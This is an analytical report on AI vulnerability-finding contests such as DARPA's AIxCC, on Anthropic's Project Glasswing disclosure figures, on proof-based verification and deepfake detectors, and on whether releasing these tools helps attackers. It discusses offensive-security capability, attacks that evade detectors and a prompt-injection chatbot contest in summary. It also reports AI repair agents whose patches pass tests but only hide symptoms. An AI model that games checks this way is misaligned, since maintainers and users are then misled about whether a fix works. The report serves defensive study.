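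A system usually has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so the repair rate will nearly always be lower than the find rate, whichever side AI helps more. The gap between 86% found and 68% repaired therefore doesn't show that attackers have an 18-point lead. Neither figure reflects any attempt to turn a crash into a break-in.

### What decided the ranking

The totals of 54 and 43 combine the results of seven systems, and no single team came close to either. The table gives each team's results. Its figures for accepted entries are calculated from the counts and accuracy rates in Zhang and colleagues, and they include some entries for real flaws that nobody had planted.

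| Team | Score | Proofs of vulnerability accepted | Patches submitted | Patches accepted | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 37 | 31 (84%) | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 24 | 19 (79%) | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 63 | 20 (32%) | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 60 | 14 (23%) | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 11 (100%) | $57,800 |
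| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 4 | 3 (75%) | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 (33%) | $7,800 |

If each of Team Atlanta's 31 patches fixed a different planted flaw, the best single system repaired about half of the 63. In the earlier example of a system with ten flaws, using that rate instead of the combined repair rate would raise the chance of a break-in from 83% to 95%. The combined rate therefore overstates the protection a defender would get from running only one of these systems.

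Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, mostly because its system kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive until the middle of the final and then almost stopped scoring. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was a Wireshark challenge, which took up about a terabyte of disk space once built. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory early on, and the system never recovered.

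The team 42-b3yond-6ug proved almost as many flaws as the winner, Team Atlanta, but a bug in how its system submitted patches meant that only three were accepted and the team finished sixth. Team Atlanta's system also silently failed on every challenge from one Java project.

For this reason Zhang and colleagues do not rank the teams' technical ability. A low score could mean weak methods, a crash or a poor strategy, and the logs do not show which. The scores reflect engineering under pressure more than the limits of AI in 2025. Such engineering still matters to a defender, who needs a tool that works all week on unfamiliar software.

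Strategy also mattered. *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison Trail of Bits made before the results, found that the finalists differed in how much risk they would take. Theori's system wrote some patches for flaws it had not proved were real, and Team Atlanta reported that three of those patches were correct. Team Atlanta's system could do the same, but the team decided against it.

Theori lost 16.3 points to the accuracy penalty. Without it, Theori would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits. The second-place prize was $1.5 million larger than the third-place prize.

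From a software maintainer's point of view, though, the penalty for wrong patches looks light. Theori submitted 20 right patches and 43 wrong ones, and lost 7% of its score. The Fuzzing Brain team submitted 14 right patches and 46 wrong ones, and lost 8%. The organizers applied the penalty separately to each challenge, and most of these wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, so they didn't reduce the rest of each team's score. Across all seven teams, 99 of 202 patches were accepted, and a maintainer who received them all would have had to work out which ones were right.

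Systems were also uneven at recognizing false alarms. The organizers sent out 13 reports of possible flaws, five of them false. The best team judged ten correctly. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and the Fuzzing Brain team built systems that could only confirm a report, by matching it to a crash the system had found, so they could not earn points for rejecting false ones.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much the flaws found by different systems overlap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think such overlap tends to favor defenders. The seven systems submitted about 200 accepted proofs for roughly 80 different flaws, planted and real, so between two and three teams found the average flaw. Team Atlanta, which had the best system, found little more than half of them, so an attacker with a different system would often have found something that a defender using Team Atlanta's had missed. Overlap between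 working tools is probably higher, because several of these systems were down for much of the final.

### What plain fuzzing could find

AIxCC's results are weaker evidence of AI's abilities than they first appear, because an older method could have found many of the same flaws. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where an input often must follow a strict format to reach the flaw.

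Their test gave fuzzing an easier task than the contest would have. They fuzzed only harnesses they knew led to a flaw, for up to six hours each on 16 processor cores, and combined the results of three runs. The finalists had 301 harnesses to choose from and did not know which ones led to flaws. The organizers had also deliberately made some of the C flaws easy to find, because they wanted those challenges to test repair.

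The finalists found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed, which is the better measure of what the new systems added. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges about a particular code change, where a language model can read the change and work out what input would trigger the flaw. Other flaws required an input that passed through a conversion or satisfied a rule, which random variation almost never gets right. Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of this success, since few teams had added much else to their fuzzers. That is a reasonable inference, but they did not test the systems with the models switched off.

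These counts also imply that all seven systems missed two flaws that plain fuzzing found. Zhang and colleagues trace such failures to mundane causes. Some systems discarded a crashing input after one run without a crash, although the flaw showed only on the second run. Others treated five nearly identical flaws in one program as a single flaw. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied just the standard techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three.

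### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A patch passes the usual automatic checks if the software still builds, the crashing input no longer crashes it and the project's own tests succeed. Passing these checks doesn't show that the patch is correct. To measure how often passing patches are wrong, Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple repair agent from Team Atlanta's system.

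The agents received an input that triggered each flaw and a report on the crash, which gave them an advantage from the start. Each agent could write up to three patches in each of three runs. Two experts then read the patches that passed the checks.

| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | 53 (84%) | 57 (90%) |
| Flaws with a patch that the experts also judged right | 33 (52%) | 31 (49%) |
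| Share of the passing results that were wrong | 38% | 46% |

MultiRetrieval repaired nine in ten flaws and was the better agent according to the automatic checks, but the experts judged that it had repaired half and was slightly worse than the other agent.

The wrong patches failed in several ways:

- Some hid the symptom. When a flaw made a program loop forever, an agent would often cap the number of repetitions and leave the cause in place.
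- Some were incomplete. They closed the route that the crashing input had taken and left another route to the same flaw open.
- Some changed what the program does. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colors along their edges, which no test checked.
- A few added a new flaw, such as a memory leak.
- Others came from ignorance of the field, as when an agent trusted the length that a network packet claims to have over the length the program had verified.

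Incomplete patches matter most for the offense-defense balance because an attacker who reads one learns where the flaw is. Heldt and colleagues saw attackers get around repairs this way. A patch that only spoils an image harms users but does not hinder the attacker.

Both agents ran on a language model from February 2025, and today's models would probably get more patches right. But the weakness in the checks doesn't depend on the model, because tests that miss a wrong patch will miss it whoever wrote it.

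AIxCC's own checks were stricter, because they included every team's crashing inputs and a further review after the round. The two top teams had 84% and 79% of their patches accepted. Zhang and colleagues compare the 16% and 21% that were wrong with the two agents' error rates of 38% and 46%. The comparison favors the finalists somewhat, because they could hold back patches they doubted while the agents had to attempt every flaw. Shellphish, which fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes, submitted only 11 patches, and all were accepted.

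The finalists repaired 16 flaws that both agents got wrong or could not fix. But they failed on nine that at least one agent repaired, usually because their systems never found the flaw, ran out of time or broke down. Neither the finalists nor the agents repaired the remaining 11. At least seven of those were in Java, and several made the program hang. Most repair systems start from evidence of where the mistake is, and a hang leaves little of it.

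Zhang and colleagues recommend that future contests add better ways to judge whether a patch is correct, and a format in which systems attack their rivals' patches. Until someone tests the 43 repairs in these ways, that figure is best read as an upper limit on the number of correct repairs.

### The real flaws

Because the challenges used real software, systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 such flaws, six in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, ten in C and 15 in Java, with patches for 12.

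Timing probably explains much of the difference. DARPA published its count on August 8, 2025, while the organizers were still reporting flaws to the projects, and Carney's slides mark the numbers as incomplete. Zhang and colleagues used data that the organizers kept updating.

The count also depends on what someone treats as one flaw, since a single mistake can cause several crashes. Nine of the 25 are in one PDF library, and three are number overflows in the same small program. One of DARPA's 18 was no longer new by the end, because the project's maintainers had found and patched it at about the same time.

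Many of the 25 make a program run out of memory or crash, which can take a service down but does not by itself let an attacker in. Nobody knows how many real flaws the software contained, so there is no discovery rate for them to compare with the 86%.

The systems repaired 80% of the planted flaws they found but only 48% of the real ones, or 61% by DARPA's count. All 11 patches in DARPA's count were for Java. The numbers of flaws are small, but planted flaws may be easier to repair, since some were artificial back doors that a system only had to delete.

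In March 2026, outsiders could not yet check these counts. AIxCC's *Data Explorer* still listed the contest data as coming soon, pending disclosure of the remaining flaws.

### What the $152 counted

DARPA's announcement says the systems cost about $152 per "competition task" and compares this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws. Those range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides give $152 as the cost per success, where a success is a proof of vulnerability, a patch, a judgment on a report or a correct link between these.

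The slides also list total spending of $359,000 on computing and language models. At $152 per success, that would cover about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues' counts add up to only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates.

The organizers probably counted duplicate proofs in their total of successes. After its central machine failed, Lacrosse's system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Duplicates were valid and did not count against a team's accuracy, so they could easily have gone into the total. If they did, Lacrosse, which came last with one flaw found, supplied about half of the successes that made the average cost so low.

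| What the $359,000 bought | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, as DARPA seems to have counted them | About 2,360 | $152 |
| Correct submissions of any kind, without duplicates | About 430 | About $830 |
| Accepted patches | 99 | About $3,600 |
| Different flaws repaired, planted and real | 55 | About $6,500 |

The last row is the closest to what a bounty pays for, since a company pays once for each flaw. It also covers repair, which a bounty usually does not. At $6,500, the systems are still well within DARPA's range for bounties, but they no longer cost less than bounties at the low end.

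Costs also varied widely between teams. Theori spent about $1,600 per accepted patch and Team Atlanta about $3,300. Trail of Bits (2025) reported its own cost as $181 per contest point. These figures exclude the cost of building the systems. Each finalist had a separate $100,000 cloud budget for that work, in addition to its staff's time.

They also leave out the work of checking patches. Running Claude Code on all 63 planted flaws cost Zhang and colleagues $119.53 in model fees, but sorting its correct patches from its incorrect ones took a person-week.

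## Whether contest results match events outside

Since April 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners in Project Glasswing have been doing roughly what AIxCC's systems did in six days, at a much larger scale. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes how many of the findings people have confirmed, reported and patched. Those counts are the closest outside check on AIxCC's results.

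Other evidence supports the contest's finding that AI systems are good at discovering flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test, language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The May update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), includes results from partners. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as in version 148 with an older model.

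### From finding to patch

AIxCC's systems repaired 80% of the planted flaws they found, but open-source maintainers have patched a much smaller share of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them. The table combines the May figures quoted in Openwall (2026) with those Anthropic (2026) published on its disclosure dashboard in November.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
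| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported flaws without a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent them nothing more. This estimate is pessimistic because many reports were recent and some will turn out to be wrong.

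In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to timing, since most reports were still within the 90 days maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public. It also thought it was missing some patches released without an announcement. But it conceded that its reports were adding to an overloaded system and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By November, the reports from May were more than five months old, so timing was a weaker explanation.

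The queue is just as long before findings are reported to maintainers. Six outside security firms check Anthropic's findings, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 (17%). They confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others were waiting because nobody had the capacity to report them. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

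AIxCC had no such queue because software checked every reported crash automatically. DARPA's definition of a flaw made automatic checking possible and removed from the contest the step that now takes the most human work.

### The dispute over the counts

VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, puts the number of fixes at 217 out of 37,966 findings in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and calls it a staggering failure. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick, whose publisher runs a small flaw-finding service, explains why another count gives 629 fixes. The 217 are the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 also include flaws that maintainers patched without replying to the report.

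The larger number is the better measure of repair. VulnCheck counted 202 fixes in the ledger in September and only 15 more two months later, but that comparison probably misses patches in the same way. The fairer denominator is the 5,087 reported flaws, because maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has reported to them. That gives a repair rate of about 12%, still far below the contest's 80%.

VulnCheck has a stronger case for doubting Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. Under the definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. It also covers only the 17% of findings that the firms have reviewed.

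Anthropic's ledger doesn't show how often other searchers find the same flaws, a rate that matters a lot for the offense-defense balance. VulnCheck also reads the ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, but Anthropic uses "duplicate" for two of its own findings that turned out to be the same bug. It files findings that repeated a known issue under "withdrawn", together with findings it retracted for other reasons.

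In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier responded to the May update by complaining that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses this by listing a hash (a short code computed from the finding's details) for each finding. Once the details are published, outsiders can use the hash to check that Anthropic did not change them, but until then they can't check whether the flaw is real.

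### What slow repair does to the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days treats a flaw that the defender finds as a flaw that the defender fixes. The Glasswing figures suggest separating the two. Let $f$ be the share of the defender's findings that get fixed. The expected number of flaws the attacker can use becomes

$$E[S]=\min(N,A)\left(1-\frac{f\,\min(N,D)}{N}\right)$$

With $f=1$ this is the original formula. The table shows the result for a system with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard.

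| Flaws each side finds | Everything found gets fixed | 80% gets fixed, as in AIxCC | One in eight gets fixed, as in Glasswing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 8.8 |

In the first two cases, better search by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. In the last case, it always helps attackers. If both sides find $x$ flaws, the attacker can use $x(1-fx/N)$ of them, and this number keeps rising until $x=N$ whenever $f$, the share of found flaws that defenders fix, is one half or less.

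The one-in-eight share will rise as maintainers work through the reports. Attackers also did not have a model as good as Mythos Preview when the program began, which is why Anthropic restricted access to it. But in May Anthropic expected other developers to have comparable models soon, and an attacker with one could look for flaws that are still unpatched.

The repair rate also depends heavily on who owns the code. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had by then patched from Anthropic's reports. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Some firms now pay for open-source fixes. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes one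 such effort by the software company Red Hat.

### A maintainer's view

curl, the data-transfer tool whose code AIxCC also used, shows what these reports cost the people who receive them. KIberblick summarizes an account by Daniel Stenberg, who maintains it. In May, Stenberg received five findings from Mythos Preview labeled as confirmed. After hours of checking, one remained as a security flaw, and its severity was low.

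The results were little better for the later reports, which came from OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October for projects willing to receive findings that no person has reviewed. By VulnCheck's count, curl had judged 25 of the 34 published reports, rejecting 19 (76%) and accepting six as low-severity flaws. Since October 26, curl has required low- and medium-severity reports to be filed publicly, because of what it calls an avalanche of reports from all sources.

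curl is a single project, and an unusually well-tested one, so its rejection rate is probably higher than most. Still, part of the gap between 94% valid and 76% rejected comes from what people count as a flaw. A finding can be a real bug and still give an attacker nothing. AIxCC counted any crash that its harnesses could trigger, and its scores could not have predicted how maintainers would judge such findings.

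Severity ratings have the same problem. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 91% to be real but only 62% to be high or critical.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. AIxCC penalized wrong patches lightly, but outside the contest a wrong report burdens a maintainer who had no part in sending it.

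### From patch to installation

AIxCC's finalists took an average of 45 minutes to produce a patch. Anthropic's average in May for a high- or critical-severity flaw was two weeks, about 450 times as long. The two-week average is probably too low, because an average taken so early mostly reflects the flaws that maintainers could fix quickly.

A health official said hospitals take 491 days to patch. If that count begins when a patch comes out, and writing the patch takes two weeks, a hospital waits 505 days in all. Cutting the patch-writing to 45 minutes would shorten the wait by less than 3%.

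In AIxCC, a patch only had to pass the tests and a review, so the competing systems could not run into the kind of delays that affected a recent fix to PHP, the programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two critical flaws that could, under certain conditions, let a stranger run code on a server. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), by Jeff Borek and Mike Linksvayer, traces the work behind that release. Follow-up work from a 2024 security audit had found early signs of the problem behind one of the flaws. Fixing it safely then required hard choices about compatibility, reliability and third-party extensions, and the PHP Foundation admitted weaknesses in its own decision-making during that work.

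The release did not protect anyone who had not installed it, and PHP's developers cannot control who does. Meanwhile, attackers learn from the release. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Open-source projects usually try to keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready, but clues can get out early because the projects develop in public. If Madhavapeddy is right, projects have less time both to release the fix and to get it installed.

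Averages also understate the risk because attackers can choose whom to attack. Suppose each of 50 hospitals independently has a 90% chance of having installed a patch by a given date. An attacker who needs only one of them has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one without the patch. The contests mostly set attackers against a few opponents who had all prepared, and none included an organization that was unaware it was running the software under attack.

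### Flaws that attackers never used

The field data also contain good news for defenders. VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs, entries in the public catalog of known flaws, to Anthropic's work. As of November 9, it knew of attackers using two of them.

VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very useful to attackers, but we would also expect it if defenders had found useful flaws first and fixed them. The figure also covers only flaws that are already public, many of them for just a few months. Similarly, Mosk's comparison of firms with and without early access found that the extra disclosures brought no increase in the number of flaws that attackers exploited.

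AIxCC gave as many points for proving a flaw that no attacker would bother with as for proving one that lets an attacker into a bank's network. If attackers would have ignored most of the flaws a team found, its high score overstates how much its work would help defenders.

### Proofs instead of patches

A defender can avoid part of the queue by proving that a whole class of flaws is absent. The traditional obstacle is the labor required. Proving the security of seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

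Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the method works:

1. The researchers take a library and one of its existing fuzzing harnesses, and compile the two into a single program with added checks that turn any illegal use of memory into a crash.
2. Software translates this program into a mathematical statement, roughly that it finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
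3. Claude writes a proof of the statement. If it discovers a real bug on the way, it patches the library and proves the statement for the patched version.
4. Rocq, a separate program for checking proofs, verifies every step, so nobody has to trust Claude or read the proof, which typically runs to about 600,000 lines.

An agent could stop a program from crashing by removing most of its features, which the Cyber Grand Challenge's availability score was meant to prevent. The researchers therefore penalized patches and logged them for audit. Across 239 harnesses, they found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to try.

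A contest tests a defense only against the attacks people entered, while a proof covers every input within its scope, including those nobody has thought of. In the zero-day model, a proof brings $N$ to zero for one class of flaw in the code it covers, so searching that code harder for such flaws doesn't help the attacker.

The main limit is the harness. Lim and colleagues give the example of a library that opens, reads and closes a file. Its harness reads once, and the proof that this never crashes is correct. But the library has a bug that appears when a program reads twice, which is normal use. AIxCC had the same limit, because it did not count flaws that no harness could reach. Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that allow every legal sequence of calls, and have published them for 29 libraries. Proofs using these harnesses are harder because they have to cover sequences of any length.

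The proofs also apply to versions of the libraries compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers use, and only to programs that do one thing at a time. Like any other fix, a patched library protects users only once they install it.

In a contest with no attackers, entrants tried to verify the standard library of Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a tool that writes its own check for every eligible function. It produced 16,748 checks and verified 11,970 of them (71%), about ten times what 15 months of manual work had achieved. The remaining checks don't necessarily indicate bugs, since a check can fail for other reasons.

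### Fakes in circulation

For fake media, the nearest counterpart to the Glasswing counts is a collection of fakes that people actually encountered. Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) built one, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, with material from social media and from users of a deepfake-detection service during 2024. It has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

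The AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images compared with their results on earlier benchmarks. A detector whose AUC fell by half from 0.96 would do no better than chance. Facebook's contest had also found a drop, but its best detectors still had an AUC of 0.73 on internet clips, so it understated how badly detectors can do on material their makers did not anticipate.

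Commercial detectors did better, as did open-source ones trained further on part of the new collection, but none matched the accuracy of human forensic analysts. The benefit of further training is consistent with the results of the 2021 DeepFake Game Competition, where knowing the opponent's fakes helped more than using a more complicated model. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since 2024, so the exact figures are out of date.

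The collection resembles the clips a fact-checker handles more than those a platform does. People often send a clip to a detection service because they already doubt it, and a fact-checker can combine the detector's score with other evidence, such as where the clip first appeared. A platform that screens every upload has neither the prior doubt nor the other evidence, and at the error rates the contests found, most of its alarms would be false. Contests also didn't reward speed, since a fake caught on the last day counted as much as one caught on the first. On a social network, most of a clip's eventual viewers may have watched it before anyone runs a detector on it.

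## Whether the contests spread offensive capability

A contest can shift the balance it measures. Its organizers pay people to find new ways of attacking, and the programs, the collected attacks and the participants' skills remain afterwards. Other governments can copy the format. How much this helps attackers depends on what they would have had without the contest.

### When publishing helps attackers

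*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a general way to assess how much publishing research helps attackers. Publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a result but could not have produced it. Weaker attackers can't apply it, and stronger ones don't need it. New ideas mostly help skilled attackers, code helps less skilled ones, and trained models help those who can't afford the training.

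If $N$ groups want to attack, a share $u$ of them can use the release, and a share $h$ would have had something equivalent anyway, the release adds

$$N\,(u-h)$$

capable attackers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 groups could build an automated flaw-finder themselves. If a released one needs a large cloud installation that 50 groups can run, the release adds 30. If someone repackages it for a single machine and 500 groups can run it, it adds 480.

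Defenders gain from the same release if they lacked the knowledge, a good fix exists and the fix is easy to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe think software flaws meet these conditions well, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute updates over the internet. AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases. The slow repairs after Project Glasswing suggest that Shevlane and Dafoe were too hopeful about fixing software.

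The usual reply is that serious attackers already have the methods. Zhuo and colleagues argue that safeguards on AI models slow misuse only temporarily, because attackers can run models on their own computers and remove the safeguards. When OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019, two master's students published a replica to show that the delay was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe answer that one should count all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable. They also reject the excuse that another group would soon publish the same thing, since every group could make the same excuse. A researcher should ask which decision the whole field ought to make. Contest organizers are in an unusual position because their rules bind every entrant at once.

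### Tools from 2016 and 2017

Competitors in the Cyber Grand Challenge sold most of the technology they developed for it. According to *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021), a CSET study of the Chinese contests that followed, ForAllSecure won a contract to deploy Mayhem on Defense Department systems, and other competitors sold their technology to security firms.

Team Shellphish published its source code, and TechBeacon's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge recap* predicted that the release would motivate further work on security. Cary records only one foreign use of a competitor's published code. A source familiar with China's first contest said that one Chinese team, which did not win, had simply copied the code.

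An attacker would have gained little from that code. It was written for an operating system that DARPA had invented, and its fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop, was already free to download.

The image contest at NIPS 2017 produced a tool that spread much further among researchers. TsAIL published its winning attack, and programmers added it to CleverHans and Foolbox, two free libraries for testing how easily classifiers can be fooled. Without the contest, attackers might have lacked this method for a while, but the method refined a kind of attack that had already been published. The documented uses are tests of defenses. For example, the published code of the 2017 attacks made it easier for Xie and colleagues to show how weak that year's winning defense was. There seems to be no public record of a criminal using the attack.

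### The systems AIxCC released

DARPA (2024) announced after the semifinal that AIxCC finalists had to agree to release their systems under a recognized open-source license to compete in the final and accept prizes. An OpenSSF staff member wrote on Openwall's mailing list that the long-term hope was for such tools to find and fix flaws in all software.

Four of the seven teams released their systems on August 8, 2025, the day DARPA named the winners. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* scheduled the other three releases for later that month. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* now links to the semifinal and final versions of all seven systems. It also offers the scoring software and SHERPA, a tool that writes fuzzing harnesses.

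In *OSS-CRS* (2026), Chin, Kim and colleagues examined all seven systems more than half a year after the final and found them largely unusable outside their original teams. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organizers had since shut down. One exception was Buttercup, the runner-up. Its developer, Trail of Bits, released a version for a typical laptop, according to the company's *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025).

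Chin and colleagues then removed the obstacle with OSS-CRS, a framework that runs such systems on one machine against any of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Most of the group are at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind Team Atlanta. Adapting three flaw-finding parts of the winning system took at least eight person-days. The group ran the adapted system on eight projects, with a limit of 24 hours and $50 in model fees for each, and found ten previously unknown flaws, three of high severity. Assuming one run per project, the model fees came to at most $40 per flaw.

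This second release sharply increased $u$ in the formula above. OSS-CRS can also send its requests to models on the user's own servers, where no AI company would notice a suspicious pattern in them.

The tools also help more with finding flaws than with fixing them. Of the first five that Chin and colleagues connected to OSS-CRS, four find flaws and one fixes them. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20% to 40% were wrong despite passing every automatic check. An attacker only needs to find flaws, so the weakness in repair hurts only the defender.

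Defenders have nonetheless put the systems to use, and the uses on record come mainly from the teams that built them.

| Who searched | Flaws found | Where | Fixed when counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, to February 2026 | 62 | 26 projects | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, with OSS-CRS | 25 | 16 projects | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | Linux kernel and other software | Not stated |
| All finalists, in DARPA's bonus program to March 2026 | 83 | More than 30 projects | Not stated |

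The figures for Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug come from Woeste's *Hack to the Future*. The rows probably overlap. The bonus program paid up to $10,000 per project for flaws in important software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA awarded $830,000 of the $1.4 million available.

The Fuzzing Brain team's repair rate, 58%, is far above the 12% for flaws that Anthropic had reported by November 2026. FuzzingBrain, the team's account of its campaign, says that the team chose projects that accept bug reports and often included a proposed patch. The team also sent dozens of reports, while Anthropic sent thousands.

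Nobody seems to have publicly documented an attack that used a released AIxCC system. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because intruders don't say how they found a flaw and victims seldom find out. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, warning that the same tools could give attackers an advantage, but he cites no case.

Attackers also had alternatives to the contest code. Plain fuzzing found more than half of AIxCC's planted flaws, and general-purpose models have improved so fast at finding flaws that a capable attacker in late 2026 hardly needs contest code from 2025. The release probably mattered most to attackers with little money, if Cybersecurity Dive is right that these tools cost far less to run than the big AI companies' products. Some of the people making that comparison work at Trail of Bits and have an interest in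 it.

### Attacks and fakes published as data

Contest data can be more dangerous than a tool when it contains a real, unfixed flaw. AIxCC's systems had found such flaws by accident, so the organizers planned to hold back the challenges and logs until maintainers had heard about the flaws. OpenSSF brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a nonprofit, which had the security company Ada Logics check them. By Woeste's count, Ada Logics reproduced 27 real issues before anyone reported them.

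Some information still got out early. Several projects had fixed flaws before the reports arrived, probably because the teams had already contributed new fuzzing harnesses that exposed the same flaws. This helped the maintainers, but an open-source project's harnesses are usually public, so an attacker could have run them too.

Later disclosure practices have varied. Chin and colleagues withheld details of the flaws they found until 30 days after a fix. FuzzingBrain's public list includes flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed, along with their types and sometimes the affected part of the program. Attackers can use these entries to decide where to look, while the projects' users don't benefit until a patch exists.

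Releasing fakes and chat logs carries less risk. Peng and colleagues released the fakes that contestants had made for both editions of the DeepFake Game Competition. Developers can train detectors on these fakes, but a forger can't run one to make another. Debenedetti and colleagues published the conversations from their chatbot contest, which used models from 2023. Amazon's defenders improved partly by training on similar conversations. An attacker could copy an old conversation, but these records mainly help defenders, who have to prepare for many attacks at once.

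### Opened detectors and tiered access

Publishing a deepfake detector lets forgers test their fakes against it. After Facebook released its contest winners' code, Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues attacked the winning models in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (2020). Three of the four researchers had helped build the contest's data. The team found the models easy to bypass, even without complete knowledge of them, and some of the changes to videos that worked were easy for attackers to share. Changes tuned on one detector also worked on others, so keeping a single winner secret would have protected it only partly.

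*The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) describes the general problem that a detector becomes easier for forgers to evade as more people gain access to it. The paper distinguishes five levels of detector exposure, most of which have a rough counterpart in the contests.

| Who can use the detector | What Leibowicz and colleagues expect | Closest contest case |
|---|---|---|
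| Anyone, with the trained model in hand | Determined forgers can hide everything it looks for | Facebook's winners after their release |
| Anyone, through unlimited queries | Determined forgers eventually get through | Practice phase of the SaTML chatbot contest |
| Nobody outside, but the design is public | Only well-resourced groups can rebuild it | Winning methods described in contest papers |
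| Vetted users, with limited queries | Sharing costs little effectiveness | DeepFake Game Competition 2022, with two entries a day |
| One organization, in secret | It still fails on unfamiliar fakes | Facebook's contest before the release |

Two contests measured how much publishing a defense weakens it, and their results differ. The classifier published during the NIPS 2017 contest lost 18 points in two months, but in ADD 2023 most forgers gained nothing from having a published speech detector to practice on. One team fooled it often, which fits the view of Leibowicz and colleagues that publishing a detector helps only forgers skilled enough to exploit it.

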